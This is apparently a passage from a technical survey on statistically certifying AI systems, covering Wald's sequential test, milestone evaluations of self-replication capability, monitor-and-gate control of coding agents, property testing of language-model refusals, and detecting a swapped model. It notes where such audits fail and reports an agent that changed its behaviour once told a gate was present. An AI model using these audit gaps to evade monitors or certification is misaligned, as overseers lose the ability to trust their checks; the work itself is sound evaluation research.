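Certification takes 326 runs if none fail (ln 19 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.944/0.00905, rounded up). Each failure divides R by ten, and it takes about 254 more clean runs (ln 10 / 0.00905) to make up for it.

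| Failures so far | Clean runs needed to certify | Reject if the latest failure comes when the number of clean runs is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 580 | never |
| 2 | 835 | 183 |
| 3 | 1,089 | 437 |

A fixed plan with the same two error chances needs 628 runs and allows two failures. Wald's test takes about 410 runs on average if the model's failure rate is 0.1 per cent, and about 250 if it is 1 per cent. With an unlucky sequence of results, Wald's test can take many more than 628 runs.

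The bound α holds because every sequence of results that ends with R reaching 19 for the first time is at least 19 times as probable for a model at p1 as for a model at p0. The probabilities of these sequences add up to at most 1 for the model at p1, so they add up to at most 1/19 for the model at p0. A model with a failure rate above p0 is even less likely to pass.

Wald's thresholds are approximations, so the threshold of 19 guarantees an error chance of at most one-nineteenth, or 5.3 per cent, slightly more than the 5 per cent the auditor asked for. In an example that Legay and Delahaye take from Håkan Younes, the intended error chances are 20 and 10 per cent, but the thresholds guarantee only that they are at most 22.2 and 12.5 per cent. In 10,000 simulations, the error rates were no more than 17.5 and 8.2 per cent. An auditor who needs a strict 5 per cent limit can replace the threshold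 of 19 with 1/α, or 20, which raises the requirement from 326 clean runs to 332.

### Peeking at the results

Wald's proof holds no matter when the auditor stops testing. Because the fixed-sample bounds in the previous section lack this property, an auditor who uses them with a 1 per cent limit on the failure rate has to choose one plan in advance: no failures in 299 runs, at most one in 473, at most two in 628, or at most three in 773.

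Suppose the auditor instead tries the tests of 299, 473, 628 and 773 runs in turn and stops at the first one that the model passes. A model with a failure rate just above 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing at 299 runs. It has a further 2.6 per cent chance of passing at 473, 1.8 at 628 and 1.4 at 773, so the total error chance is about 11 per cent. The total grows because each failed test gives the model another chance to pass by luck. An auditor who kept going indefinitely would almost certainly certify the model.

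Professional tools contain this mistake. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) surveyed the default methods of statistical model checkers in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. Of ten tools that decide how many runs are needed to reach a chosen accuracy, only two used a method with a valid guarantee. Many calculated a confidence interval after every run and stopped once it was narrow enough. Stopping this way invalidates the guarantee even for the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is exact when the number of runs is fixed in advance.

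Budde and colleagues recommend calculating the sample size in advance from the worst case of the Clopper-Pearson interval. Estimating a probability to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence then takes 9,701 runs, about half as many as Hoeffding's inequality requires. For deciding whether a probability is above or below a threshold, they consider Wald's test efficient and sound, provided the auditor accepts that answers may be wrong inside the indifference region.

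### Neural policies in simulators

Pham, Li and Sun (2020), in *SOCRATES*, applied Wald's test to neural networks, testing single inputs rather than whole runs. One of their examples is a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions, which should never give a particular output when its inputs lie in a certain range. They tested whether it met this requirement on at least 95 per cent of inputs, with an indifference region of half a percentage point on each side. The network passed after 300 random inputs, in less than a second.

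Pham and colleagues say the verdict shows that the network satisfies the property on at least 95.5 per cent of inputs, but the test gives 95 per cent confidence only that the share is above 94.5 per cent, because it allows either verdict when the true share lies between those two figures. An auditor who wants to certify a given rate should therefore put the whole indifference region on the safe side of that rate, as in the purchase example.

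A second program in SOCRATES searched for a violation directly and found one in less than a second. Across 2,494 tasks, the sampling test accepted 2,280 at a threshold of 99 per cent, but the search found violations in about 1,000. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, the sampling test accepted the network's behaviour around all 99 images tested, but for 89 of them the search found a slightly altered version that changed the network's answer. Both results can be right, because the sampling test measures how common violations are and can accept a network that has rare ones.

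Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) tested whole runs in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*. Their main example is Racetrack, a game in which a car on a grid must reach a goal without hitting a wall. At each step the driver chooses how to accelerate, but by chance the choice sometimes has no effect. The formal model of the game leaves the driver's choices open. Once a neural network makes them, the outcome depends only on chance, so the auditor can sample complete drives and count the crashes.

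Gros and colleagues used the results to draw heat maps of where each network drove unsafely. Some networks were highly unsafe even though this had not shown up in the standard measures of training performance. The auditor does not need to see inside the network. However, *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) points out that the auditor does need a formal model of the task that a computer can run. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues) describes a later tool that works with Gymnasium, a common programming interface for simulated environments.

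*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents an acceptance test for control policies that a vendor supplies without revealing how they work. An episode, meaning one run of the policy, counts as a failure if the policy does not complete its task or exceeds a safety budget. Measuring only one of these would be misleading. One policy for a simulated four-legged robot failed its task in only 1.5 per cent of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8 per cent. A policy could also avoid every safety violation by ending each episode immediately, without completing its task.

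They ran 10,000 episodes for each policy and condition, resetting the simulator to a fresh random state each time so that the episodes were independent. A policy passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5 per cent. Two of the twelve policies tested without added noise passed. Another had an observed failure rate of 4.6 per cent but failed because its upper bound was 5.1 per cent.

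GS and colleagues also calculate the smallest samples that would support the same limit at 90 per cent confidence. These are 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. They suggest adding episodes only if early results indicate that certification is still feasible, but this would be peeking, because the bounds assume a sample size fixed in advance. An auditor who tried the four sample sizes in turn would certify a policy with a failure rate just above 5 per cent about 20 per cent of the time, twice the stated chance of error. In their own experiments, GS and colleagues fixed the number of episodes at 10,000, which avoids the problem.

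### Long tasks tested in pieces

Running an agent through the whole task is an inefficient way to test for dangerous abilities that take many steps, such as setting up its own servers and copying itself to them. Agents rarely complete such tasks, so an auditor would need a huge number of runs to show that completion is very unlikely. Phuong and colleagues introduced an alternative in 2024. They divided a task into milestones, set up the computer as it would be at the start of each one, and ran the agent from there several times.

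In these tests, the dangerous event is the agent's success, so a clean sheet means that the agent failed to reach the next milestone in every attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what such a record implies about a campaign, in which a deployed agent makes B attempts in total, each at a single milestone. The answer depends on how much of the agent's progress is lost when an attempt fails.

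Suppose the task has k milestones, and the agent has the same small probability p of passing each. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it can finish only by passing all k milestones in a row. Such a streak can begin at B − k + 1 places in the campaign and has probability p^k at each, so the completion probability is at most

(B − k + 1)·p^k, or roughly B·p^k.

If the agent keeps all its progress, its k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to place them, which gives a completion probability of roughly

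(Bp)^k / k!.

Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk if a failure erases all progress, and multiplies it by 2^k for k milestones (16 for four) if a failure erases none. Saving progress at only some milestones gives results in between. The table shows the bounds for four milestones, a 1 per cent chance of passing each, and 20 attempts.

| What a failure erases | Ways to place the successes | Completion probability at most |
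|---|---|---|
| All progress | 17 | 1 in 5.9 million |
| Progress since a checkpoint halfway | 153 | 1 in 650,000 |
| Nothing | 4,845 | 1 in 20,600 |

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to results from Phuong and colleagues. Two Gemini 1.0 models had failed all ten unguided attempts at each of four milestones in a task called "Implement paper", giving 40 clean responses per model. From these, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts a campaign could include while the probability of completion stays below 1 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence.

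If the four milestones are equally hard, 40 failures in a row are consistent with any probability p of passing a milestone up to 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or about 8.8 per cent. The probability of passing all four in a row is then at most about 0.006 per cent. In 169 attempts, a streak of four can begin at 166 places, which keeps the bound on the probability of any such streak just under 1 per cent. Equal difficulty is the worst case for this bound, so the result also holds for milestones of unequal difficulty. A more exact computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185 attempts.

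If the agent keeps all its progress, the same 40 responses cover only 10 attempts. Ten is the more cautious number for an agent that can save files, passwords or notes between attempts.

The size of the audit also depends on how much progress a failure erases. To show that a campaign of a million attempts at a four-milestone task has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing it, an auditor needs about 1,200 clean responses if every failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if failures erase none.

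These savings over testing complete runs come from multiplying the milestone probabilities, which is valid only under strong assumptions. One is that the probability of passing each milestone stays below the tested value whatever happened earlier in the campaign. Suppose instead that in 8.8 per cent of campaigns the agent is in a state that leads it to pass every milestone, perhaps because of the wording of its instructions. If each test starts a fresh campaign, the agent still has a 2.5 per cent chance of producing 40 clean responses. But it would complete the task in 8.8 per cent of campaigns, with only four attempts in each. An agent that learns from its failed attempts would also break this assumption. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't find a route around a milestone.

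The prepared states must also match those the agent reaches by itself, or at least not make the milestones harder to pass. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the audit does not test it. They cite Højmark and colleagues, who found in 2024 that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

An experiment in *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the starting state can matter. One agent worked on a task for a few steps, and then a second agent took over its files. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5 per cent of these live relays, about 11.8 per cent of runs started from saved copies of the files, and 17.8 per cent of runs started from a clean workspace. The clean start overstated the risk in this case, but it could understate the risk in other tasks.

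### Tests for changed agents

Saved states are also useful when a developer changes an agent that is already in use. Zhao, Xu and colleagues consider agents whose actions pass through a monitor, a second model that scores the risk of each action. A gate then uses the score to allow the action, end the run, or refuse the action and let the agent try something else. Before making the gate stricter, the developer wants to know how much harm the agent would do under the new rule.

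The developer can answer part of this question from old logs. For each recorded run, the developer checks where the new gate would first have acted differently. If it never would have, the recorded outcome still holds. If it would have ended the run, the log up to that point is enough. But if it would have blocked an action and let the agent continue, the log does not show what the agent would have done next. The developer can then restore the saved state at that point and rerun the rest.

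Zhao, Xu and colleagues tried this with 7,200 recorded runs of a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated test computer. They considered two gates that refuse risky actions and let the agent retry, and required that at most 25 per cent of runs involve harm.

| Share of runs with harm | Gate that acts in 14% of runs | Gate that acts in 41% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Range allowed by the logs alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
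| Estimate after reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The developer could not decide either case from the logs alone. With the reruns, the developer would reject the gate that acts less often and approve the other, and live tests led to the same decisions. Once the logs existed, the reruns took about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. The reruns slightly underestimated how often harm occurred in the live runs.

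The logs must also record when the harm occurred. In a separate set of 300 runs with a gate that ends the run, the researchers could certify that harm would occur in at most 6.4 per cent of runs. Without the timing, the limit rose to 15.9 per cent, because they could not tell whether the gate would have acted before the harm.

They also derive a lower limit on the number of tests. For a live test, any valid procedure that certifies a model with failure rate p1 with probability at least 1 − β needs an average of at least

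kl(1 − β, α) / kl(p1, p0)

runs, where kl(x, y) = x·ln(x/y) + (1 − x)·ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)) measures how easily the results reveal the difference between two rates. In the purchase example this comes to 393 runs, so Wald's test, at about 410, leaves almost nothing to gain from a cleverer procedure. A similar formula applies to reruns, with an allowance for restored runs that behave differently from live ones. If that difference could account for the whole gap between the estimated harm and the limit, no number of reruns can certify the change. For the gate that acts in 41 per cent of runs, this would happen if restoration could shift the probability of harm in the rerun cases by about 26 percentage points.

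Replacing the model leaves much less to reuse. When Zhao, Xu and colleagues gave a new model the inputs from 99 recorded runs, it reproduced none of the runs, so they would have had to test it from the beginning.

### Endless runs, imperfect simulators and strategic users

"No unauthorised purchase within 50 steps" is easier to test than "no unauthorised purchase ever". An agent with even a one-in-a-million chance of a violation at every step will almost certainly commit one eventually, but a test of a few thousand steps will probably miss it. Existing methods for unlimited runs need extra knowledge about the system, such as the number of its states and the smallest probability of moving between them. Even with that knowledge, the test runs can be impractically long. Budde and colleagues derive a safe cut-off for each run when estimating one kind of average over unlimited runs, and in their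 example a system with only five states would need a limit of more than 500 million steps. An auditor of a language-model agent will usually have to put a step limit in the claim and make sure that the deployed agent stops or starts afresh at that limit.

Average losses can be hard to bound even in short runs. Budde and colleagues give an example in which one run in 1,000 has a very large value. After 500 runs, a textbook 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true average only about 39 per cent of the time, because most samples missed the rare run. A valid upper bound on the average loss requires a known limit on the loss from a single run.

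A certificate from a simulator applies only to the simulator, and small differences from reality can matter. In CORE-RL, one policy for steering a simulated robot to a goal passed with a failure rate of 2.9 per cent. With random noise scaled to 5 per cent of each sensor's range, the failure rate rose to 39 per cent. Noise in the robot's movements, even at twice that level, made almost no difference. Testing a grid of such conditions shows which simulator errors would matter, but only among the kinds the auditor thought to include. Simulated deployments of language models have the same problem.

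Users are harder to simulate than sensors because they can read the agent's replies and change their approach. Legay and Delahaye warn that statistical model checking works only when every choice the system does not make itself is random. An auditor can meet this condition by simulating users who choose their messages at random from a fixed distribution, but the resulting violation rate may not apply to real users. If one opening message in 1,000 leads the agent to make an unauthorised purchase, random users will cause a violation in 0.1 per cent of runs, while a user who has found that message can cause one every time.

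For small formal models such as Racetrack, Gros and colleagues note that exact model checking can calculate the highest probability of a violation over all possible strategies. Nobody has a comparable model of everything a person might type. The certificate in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* allows for users who adapt, but it assumes that no conversation raises the agent's chance of passing a milestone above the tested value.

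The agent may also respond to the test conditions. When Zhao, Xu and colleagues told an agent in its instructions that a gate was in place, it aborted 181 of 400 runs, more than they had predicted from logs of runs without the announcement. When they used the same gate without announcing it, the live results were consistent with the prediction.

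## Property testing: few queries, approximate answers

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer loan enquiries, and every answer looks reasonable. The model may still be unfair if changing only the applicant's name changes its answer. An auditor cannot find this fault by judging answers one at a time and counting failures. Property testing looks for such faults by checking small groups of related answers together.

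### Distance and testers

A function is "ε-far" from a property if more than a fraction ε of its answers would have to change for it to have the property. A property tester must accept functions with the property and reject those that are ε-far, each with probability at least 2/3.

Many testers have one-sided error, meaning they always accept a function that has the property. When one rejects, it has found a contradiction, such as two answers that no function with the property could both give. An auditor who runs the tester three times and accepts only if every run accepts reduces the chance of accepting an ε-far function from 1/3 to 1/27, or 3.7 per cent. This is the error chance α for the certificate "the model is within ε of having the property".

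Allowing approximate answers makes some properties trivial to test. Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, gives the example of strings with an even number of ones. Deciding exactly whether a string has this property requires reading every bit. But if the number of ones is odd, changing any single bit makes it even, so every long string is close to the property and a tester can accept without reading anything. An auditor should therefore first ask whether being close to a property is worth certifying.

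Property testing grew out of a paper by Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld on checking whether programs compute what they should. Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan then identified what made such checks work, and Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Dana Ron began the general study of testers in the late 1990s.

### The linearity test

Let f be a function that takes a string of ℓ bits and returns one bit. The function is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, where addition is bit by bit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The linear functions are exactly the parities, each of which returns 1 if the number of ones in some fixed set of positions is odd and 0 otherwise.

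The Blum-Luby-Rubinfeld test picks x and y at random, queries f at x, y and x + y, and rejects unless f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). A linear function always passes. Suppose f is a linear function with a small fraction d of its answers flipped. Each of the three inputs is uniformly random on its own, so each has probability d of having a flipped answer. The test rejects if exactly one of the three answers is flipped, which happens with probability at least 3d − 6d².

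It is harder to show that a function unlike any linear function can't pass most checks. The proof in Goldreich (2016), *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*, defines φ(x) as the most common value of f(x + y) − f(y) over all y, where each y's value counts as one vote for what f(x) should be. Suppose that checks fail with probability ρ < 1/6.

- The functions f and φ differ on at most a share 2ρ of inputs. Wherever they differ, at least half the votes contradict f(x), and each of those votes is a failed check.
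- At every input x, at least a share 1 − 2ρ of the votes are for φ(x). Two random votes on the same x can disagree only if one of two random checks fails.
- The function φ is exactly linear. For any x and y, one can use a random r to pick one vote each on φ(x), φ(y) and φ(x + y), in such a way that the three votes always add up. Each vote is wrong with probability at most 2ρ, which is less than 1/3, so for some r all three are right.

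A function that fails few checks is therefore close to a linear one. By this argument, each check fails with probability at least d/2 or 1/6, whichever is smaller. For functions that return a single bit, Mihir Bellare and colleagues proved that this probability is at least d.

If f is more than 1 per cent from linear, it passes n checks with probability at most 0.99^n. This is the zero-failure bound applied to checks instead of tests, so 299 clean checks (897 queries) certify at 95 per cent confidence that f is within 1 per cent of linear. The number of checks does not depend on the input length ℓ, so 897 queries suffice both for 10-bit inputs, of which there are only 1,024, and for 1,000-bit inputs, of which 897 is a negligible share. Bellare and colleagues' sharper bounds show that each check fails with probability at least 2.94 per cent for every f more than 1 per cent from linear, so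 101 clean checks are enough.

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) points out that the test does not reveal which of the 2^ℓ linear functions f is close to. The vote can still recover that function's value at any chosen x, because f(x + y) − f(y) equals that value for most y. A language model's answer to one prompt has no such relation to its answers to random other prompts.

### When small checks reveal a large fault

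*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) uses linearity to illustrate the general principle that testers work well when a function far from having the property violates it locally in many places. Rubinfeld and Sudan formalize this with a list of local conditions, each involving a few inputs, such that every ε-far function violates at least a fraction ρ of them. Checking about ln(1/α)/ρ random conditions is then enough to limit the chance of error to α.

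A list of conditions can define a property exactly, yet checking a few of them at random can be a poor test of that property. For example, a sequence of 0s and 1s is sorted if no 1 comes directly before a 0. In a sequence of 500,000 1s followed by 500,000 0s, half of the entries would have to change for it to be sorted, but only one of the 999,999 neighbouring pairs is out of order. A tester who compares a random pair of neighbours will almost certainly miss the fault, while one who compares the entries at two random positions will find it about half the time.

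Some properties cannot be tested with few queries, however the queries are chosen. Goldreich describes a set of strings, taken from an error-correcting code, in which any 5 per cent of the positions of a random member are distributed exactly like fair coin flips, so any tester for membership has to read more than 5 per cent of the string.

Goldreich also constructs two properties such that changing a single bit can give any string either one, but testing for both together takes a number of queries proportional to the string's length. So an auditor who has shown that a model is close to being consistent and close to being impartial has not shown that it is close to being both. If changing an answer to a refusal can never remove either property, as with "refuses everything on list A" and "refuses everything on list B", then the model's distance from having both is at most the sum of its distances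 from having each.

Knowing something about the model can make testing much more powerful. Wu and colleagues consider an evaluator who knows that a model computes some parity of its input bits and wants to check whether it is the right one. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one passes five random tests with probability 1/32, however long the inputs are. Passing is also evidence that the model is correct on every input, since the right parity has no errors.

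Suppose the model computes the right parity on every 40-bit input except one. There are about 1.1 trillion inputs, and a tester would have to try 95 per cent of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the error. The linearity test will almost certainly accept this model, and it should, because the model is within one part in a trillion of linear. We could rule out a single hidden error only if we knew that the model was a parity, and nobody has comparable knowledge about a language model. Without such knowledge, acceptance means only that the model is close to having the property.

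### Monotonicity and dependence on few variables

Suppose the ℓ input bits stand for features that a request may or may not have. A function is monotone if adding a feature never changes its answer from 1 to 0. *Testing Monotonicity* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1998) gave a test whose number of queries is polynomial in ℓ/ε. The tester picks a random input, flips one random bit and checks that the answer does not go from 1 to 0 when that feature is added.

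According to Goldreich (2016), *Lecture Notes on Testing Monotonicity*, a function of ℓ features at distance d from monotone fails this check with probability at least d/ℓ. The proof repairs the function one feature at a time, swapping the two answers wherever they are in the wrong order. Swapping for one feature never increases the number of violations for another, so the share of inputs whose answers change is at most ℓ times the share of checks that fail. With 20 features, if 5,990 pairs all pass, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the function is within 1 per cent of monotone. This takes 11,980 queries, out of about a million possible inputs.

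The factor ℓ is a real weakness of this check. A function that returns 0 whenever the first feature is present, and 1 otherwise, is as far from monotone as a function can be, but the check detects this only when it flips the first feature. Comparing inputs that differ in about √ℓ features raises the chance of detection from 1/ℓ to about 1/√ℓ, and the best testers use roughly √ℓ queries for a fixed ε. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that no tester can do much better, even if it chooses each query after seeing earlier answers.

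Other testers check whether f is a k-junta, meaning that it depends on at most k of its ℓ variables. According to *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (2021), a tester that adapts its queries needs on the order of k log k + k/ε of them, which is the best possible for a fixed ε. This number does not depend on ℓ, so testing takes far fewer queries than learning the function. A tester that fixes its queries in advance needs roughly k^(3/2)/ε.

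Two recent results extend this. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) gives a tester that needs on the order of k·2^k + 1/ε queries, which is better when k is small and ε is very small. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026) gives a tester that allows numerical inputs and slightly inaccurate answers and needs roughly (k log k)/ε queries. The inaccuracy must be below a constant times ε/k². With five variables and an ε of 1 per cent, that limit is 0.0004 times the constant.

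### Patterns in a language model's answers

To apply these ideas to a language model, the auditor needs a judge that turns each answer into a label, such as "refused" or "complied", and a way to generate related prompts. The table gives the number of clean checks that certify a distance of at most 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. In the last row, the 1 per cent bound applies only to the share of pairs in the wrong order.

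| Pattern | What the tester checks | Clean checks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to reworded requests | Two random wordings of one request | 299 pairs | Rate bound and a counting argument |
| No dependence on an attribute with two equally common values | One request with each value | 149 pairs | Rate bound and a counting argument |
| Refusals persist as one quantity grows | Evenly spaced and random quantities | 798 requests | Theorem on sorted sequences |
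| Refusals persist as any of 20 danger features is added | One request with and without a feature | 5,990 pairs | Theorem on monotone functions |
| Refusals persist from a milder request to one that raters call more dangerous | A random pair of real requests | 299 pairs | Rate bound only |

To test whether a model answers reworded requests consistently, a tester can group prompts into families with the same meaning. If the most common label in a family has share s, the model would have to change a share 1 − s of its answers to label the whole family the same way. Two random wordings from that family get the same label with probability at most s, so they disagree with probability at least 1 − s. Averaged over families, the disagreement rate is therefore at least the model's distance from consistency, which is the share of answers it would have to change. Any upper bound on the disagreement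 rate is also an upper bound on this distance. For example, three disagreements in 1,000 pairs give an upper bound of 0.77 per cent on both.

The certificate covers only the wordings that the tester's method can produce. If another language model writes the paraphrases, the certificate doesn't cover misspelt requests or slang that this other model never writes. A model that helps with every dangerous request, however worded, is perfectly consistent, so the auditor needs a separate bound on its failure rate.

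Random outputs complicate the comparison. If a model refuses each wording of a request 90 per cent of the time, its answers to two wordings will disagree 18 per cent of the time even though the wording has no effect. The auditor can switch off the randomness, but the certificate will cover only that setting. The auditor can also send the same wording twice and measure how much more often the answers disagree when the wordings differ. If the model refuses one wording with probability p and another with probability q, the extra disagreement is (p − q)² on average. A gap of 10 percentage points between p and q adds only one percentage point of disagreement, which takes many pairs to detect.

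The same counting argument applies to an irrelevant attribute, such as the applicant's name in the loan example. If the attribute has two equally common values, making a disagreeing pair agree takes exactly one changed answer, so the fraction of checks that fail is twice the distance, and half as many checks are enough. Acceptance means that changing the attribute rarely changes the answer, but the model may still respond to other details that reveal the same thing, such as an address or a dialect. To test whether a decision depends on at most five of a form's 50 fields, without specifying which five, the auditor can use the theorems on juntas, provided that the tester can fill in the fields at random.

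Suppose a model is asked for help in hiding a sum of money from the tax authorities, where the sum can be any whole number of dollars up to a million. The property to test is that once the model refuses, it also refuses every larger sum. Goldreich's tester for sorted sequences queries 200 evenly spaced sums and 598 random ones, and accepts if the model never refuses one of these sums and helps with a larger one. If the 200 answers are in order, they confine the switch from helping to refusing to an interval covering 0.5 per cent of the scale. If more than 1 per cent of the model's answers would have to change to satisfy the property, then at least 0.5 per cent of the sums are refused below that interval or helped with above it, and the random sums have a 95 per cent chance of hitting one. The guarantee for comparing random pairs of sums instead requires about 60,000 pairs.

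Real requests can rarely be ranked on a single scale. An auditor can write a template with yes-or-no danger features, such as a stated wish to hurt someone or a demand for exact instructions, and use the monotonicity test. The theorem then applies to all combinations of features in that template, weighted equally. With only ten features, it takes less work to try all 1,024 combinations.

No theorem of this kind covers ordinary requests that human raters have ranked by danger. The auditor can still draw pairs of these requests and bound how often the model refuses the milder one but helps with the more dangerous one. As with the sequence of ones and zeros, the model can be far from satisfying the property even if such reversals are rare, depending on how the auditor picks the pairs.

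### Tolerant and distribution-free testing

A real model almost never has a property exactly, and an ordinary tester may reject a model that only comes close. A function at distance 0.1 per cent from linear fails about 0.3 per cent of linearity checks, so it has only a 41 per cent chance of passing 299 in a row. A tolerant tester must reject functions that are ε-far from the property and accept those within some smaller distance ε′.

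A linearity test can tolerate small faults with few queries because the share of failed checks closely follows the function's distance from linearity. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) includes a bound showing that nearly linear functions rarely fail. An auditor who runs 213 checks and allows up to two failures will accept a function at distance 0.1 per cent about 97 per cent of the time, and one at 1 per cent or more at most 5 per cent of the time. Comparing wordings also tolerates small faults well, since the disagreement rate is between one and two times the distance from the property being tested.

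The share of failed checks is a poor measure of how far a function is from monotone. The function that returns 0 exactly when the first feature is present and the parity of all the features are both about as far from monotone as possible, but the first fails 1/ℓ of the single-feature checks and the second fails about half.

Tolerant testing of juntas can take far more queries than ordinary testing. *Tolerant Junta Testing and the Connection to Submodular Optimization and Function Isomorphism* (2016) describes a simple tester that uses roughly k^k/ε queries to accept functions within ε/3 of a k-junta and reject those that are ε-far. For ten variables, k^k is ten billion, whereas the k log k in the ordinary bound is about 33. *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* later reduced the growth to less than exponential in k.

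Most of these theorems also measure distance by counting all inputs equally, although users send some prompts far more often than others. A distribution-free tester must work for any input distribution, which it can sample from but does not know. For juntas, this requires only slightly more queries. *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019) gives a tester that needs on the order of (k/ε)·log(k/ε) queries.

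The linearity test depends more heavily on uniform inputs. If each bit of x and y is 1 with probability 0.1, each bit of x + y is 1 with probability 0.18, so the third query comes from a different distribution. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) studies tests for such inputs. For an unknown distribution, a tester can first establish that f is close to linear on uniform inputs, then draw x from the unknown distribution and compare f(x) with f(x + y) − f(y) for a uniformly random y.

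This works only if the tester can choose the queries. In a log of 1,000 random 60-bit inputs, the chance that any three satisfy x + y = z is less than one in a billion, so the log almost certainly contains nothing to check. An auditor who only receives recorded conversations has the same problem, because the recordings will rarely include two versions of a request that differ in just one respect.

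### Comparing the served model with the audited one

An auditor may approve one model and later suspect that the company is serving another. If the outputs are random, the auditor needs to test whether the two models produce answers with the same probabilities. Distribution testing does this using random samples from each model. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for an auditor who can only send prompts and read the replies.

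The auditor sends each prompt to both models and scores both answers from 0 to 1, for toxicity for example. A small neural network φ, trained on the scores from earlier prompts, then bets on how the two models differ. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b is the audited model's score, b′ is the served model's score, and ε is the amount of change that the auditor will tolerate. The auditor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, or 20 for an error chance of 5 per cent.

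Suppose ε is 0 and the network has learned to score harmless answers 0.2 and toxic ones −0.2. If only the served model's answer is toxic, the wealth is multiplied by 1.4. If only the audited model's answer is toxic, it is multiplied by 0.6, and otherwise it stays the same. Nine prompts of the first kind in a row would trigger an alarm. If nothing has changed, the two scores have the same distribution, so each factor averages 1. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, even if the auditor checks the results after every prompt. For a change within the tolerance, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is no more than e^ε.

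Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each. The test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80 per cent of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts when the Llama 3 model had changed more. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent.

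They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks with no intended connection to toxicity. Toxicity rose in every case. It rose most with a group that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, even more than in a version deliberately trained to refuse less. They based the tolerance on how much the scores shifted when only the sampling settings changed. With that tolerance, the test detected all five versions. In a separate test of translation quality, it distinguished Llama 3 from a specialised multilingual model in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

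A test that raises no alarm does not certify that the model is unchanged. The 5 per cent limit applies to false alarms, and certification would need a limit on missed changes. Under some conditions on how well the network learns, the test will eventually detect any change beyond the tolerance, but no fixed number of prompts guarantees this. To certify that the average score has moved by less than some amount, the auditor could estimate the difference directly. With Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate accurate to one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence takes about 74,000 prompts to each model.

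The method also compares only the overall distributions of scores. If the audited model was harmless on one half of the prompts and toxic on the other, and the served model did the reverse, the two distributions could be identical. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not designed to detect changes confined to rare inputs, and that behaviours such as deception are hard to score from a prompt and its answer.

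### Testing a network through its weights

All of these testers query a function on inputs. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) instead studies a tester that reads individual weights of a network. The paper's basic example is a network with one hidden layer that takes a string of bits and returns 0 or 1. If 1 means failure, a network that never fails computes the constant function 0.

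A network is (ε, δ)-far from the function that always returns 0 if changing a share ε of its weights cannot make it return 0 on all but a share δ of inputs. The tester samples some input nodes and hidden nodes, reads the weights between them, and checks whether the resulting small network, after a correction, always returns 0. Deciding exactly whether the full network does so is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the network, but it grows as 1/ε^6. With ε at 10 per cent, that factor is a million, which is about the number of weights in a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden nodes, so it would be simpler to read them all.

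Access to a network's weights can reveal what random inputs miss. Czumaj and Sohler construct networks that their tester identifies as far from the constant 0 function, although random sampling would need exponentially many inputs to find one on which the network outputs 1.

Acceptance, however, means much less than it does for a tester that counts wrong answers. Suppose a network should always return 0, but it returns 1 whenever the first input bit is 1, so it fails on half of all inputs. If only one of its 1,000 hidden nodes has any effect, changing one of its 1,000 output weights to zero makes it return 0 everywhere. The network therefore counts as close, and the tester may accept it. Czumaj and Sohler prove that every network of this kind is close either to one that always returns 0 or to one that returns 1 whenever any input bit is 1.

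The results extend to networks with more layers and outputs, but still only for functions that are constant or nearly so. The guarantee also relies on weighting all inputs equally. When the distribution of inputs is unknown, even testing for the constant 0 provably takes a number of queries that grows almost in proportion to the number of input bits.

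## PAC verification: checking a claim more cheaply than learning the model

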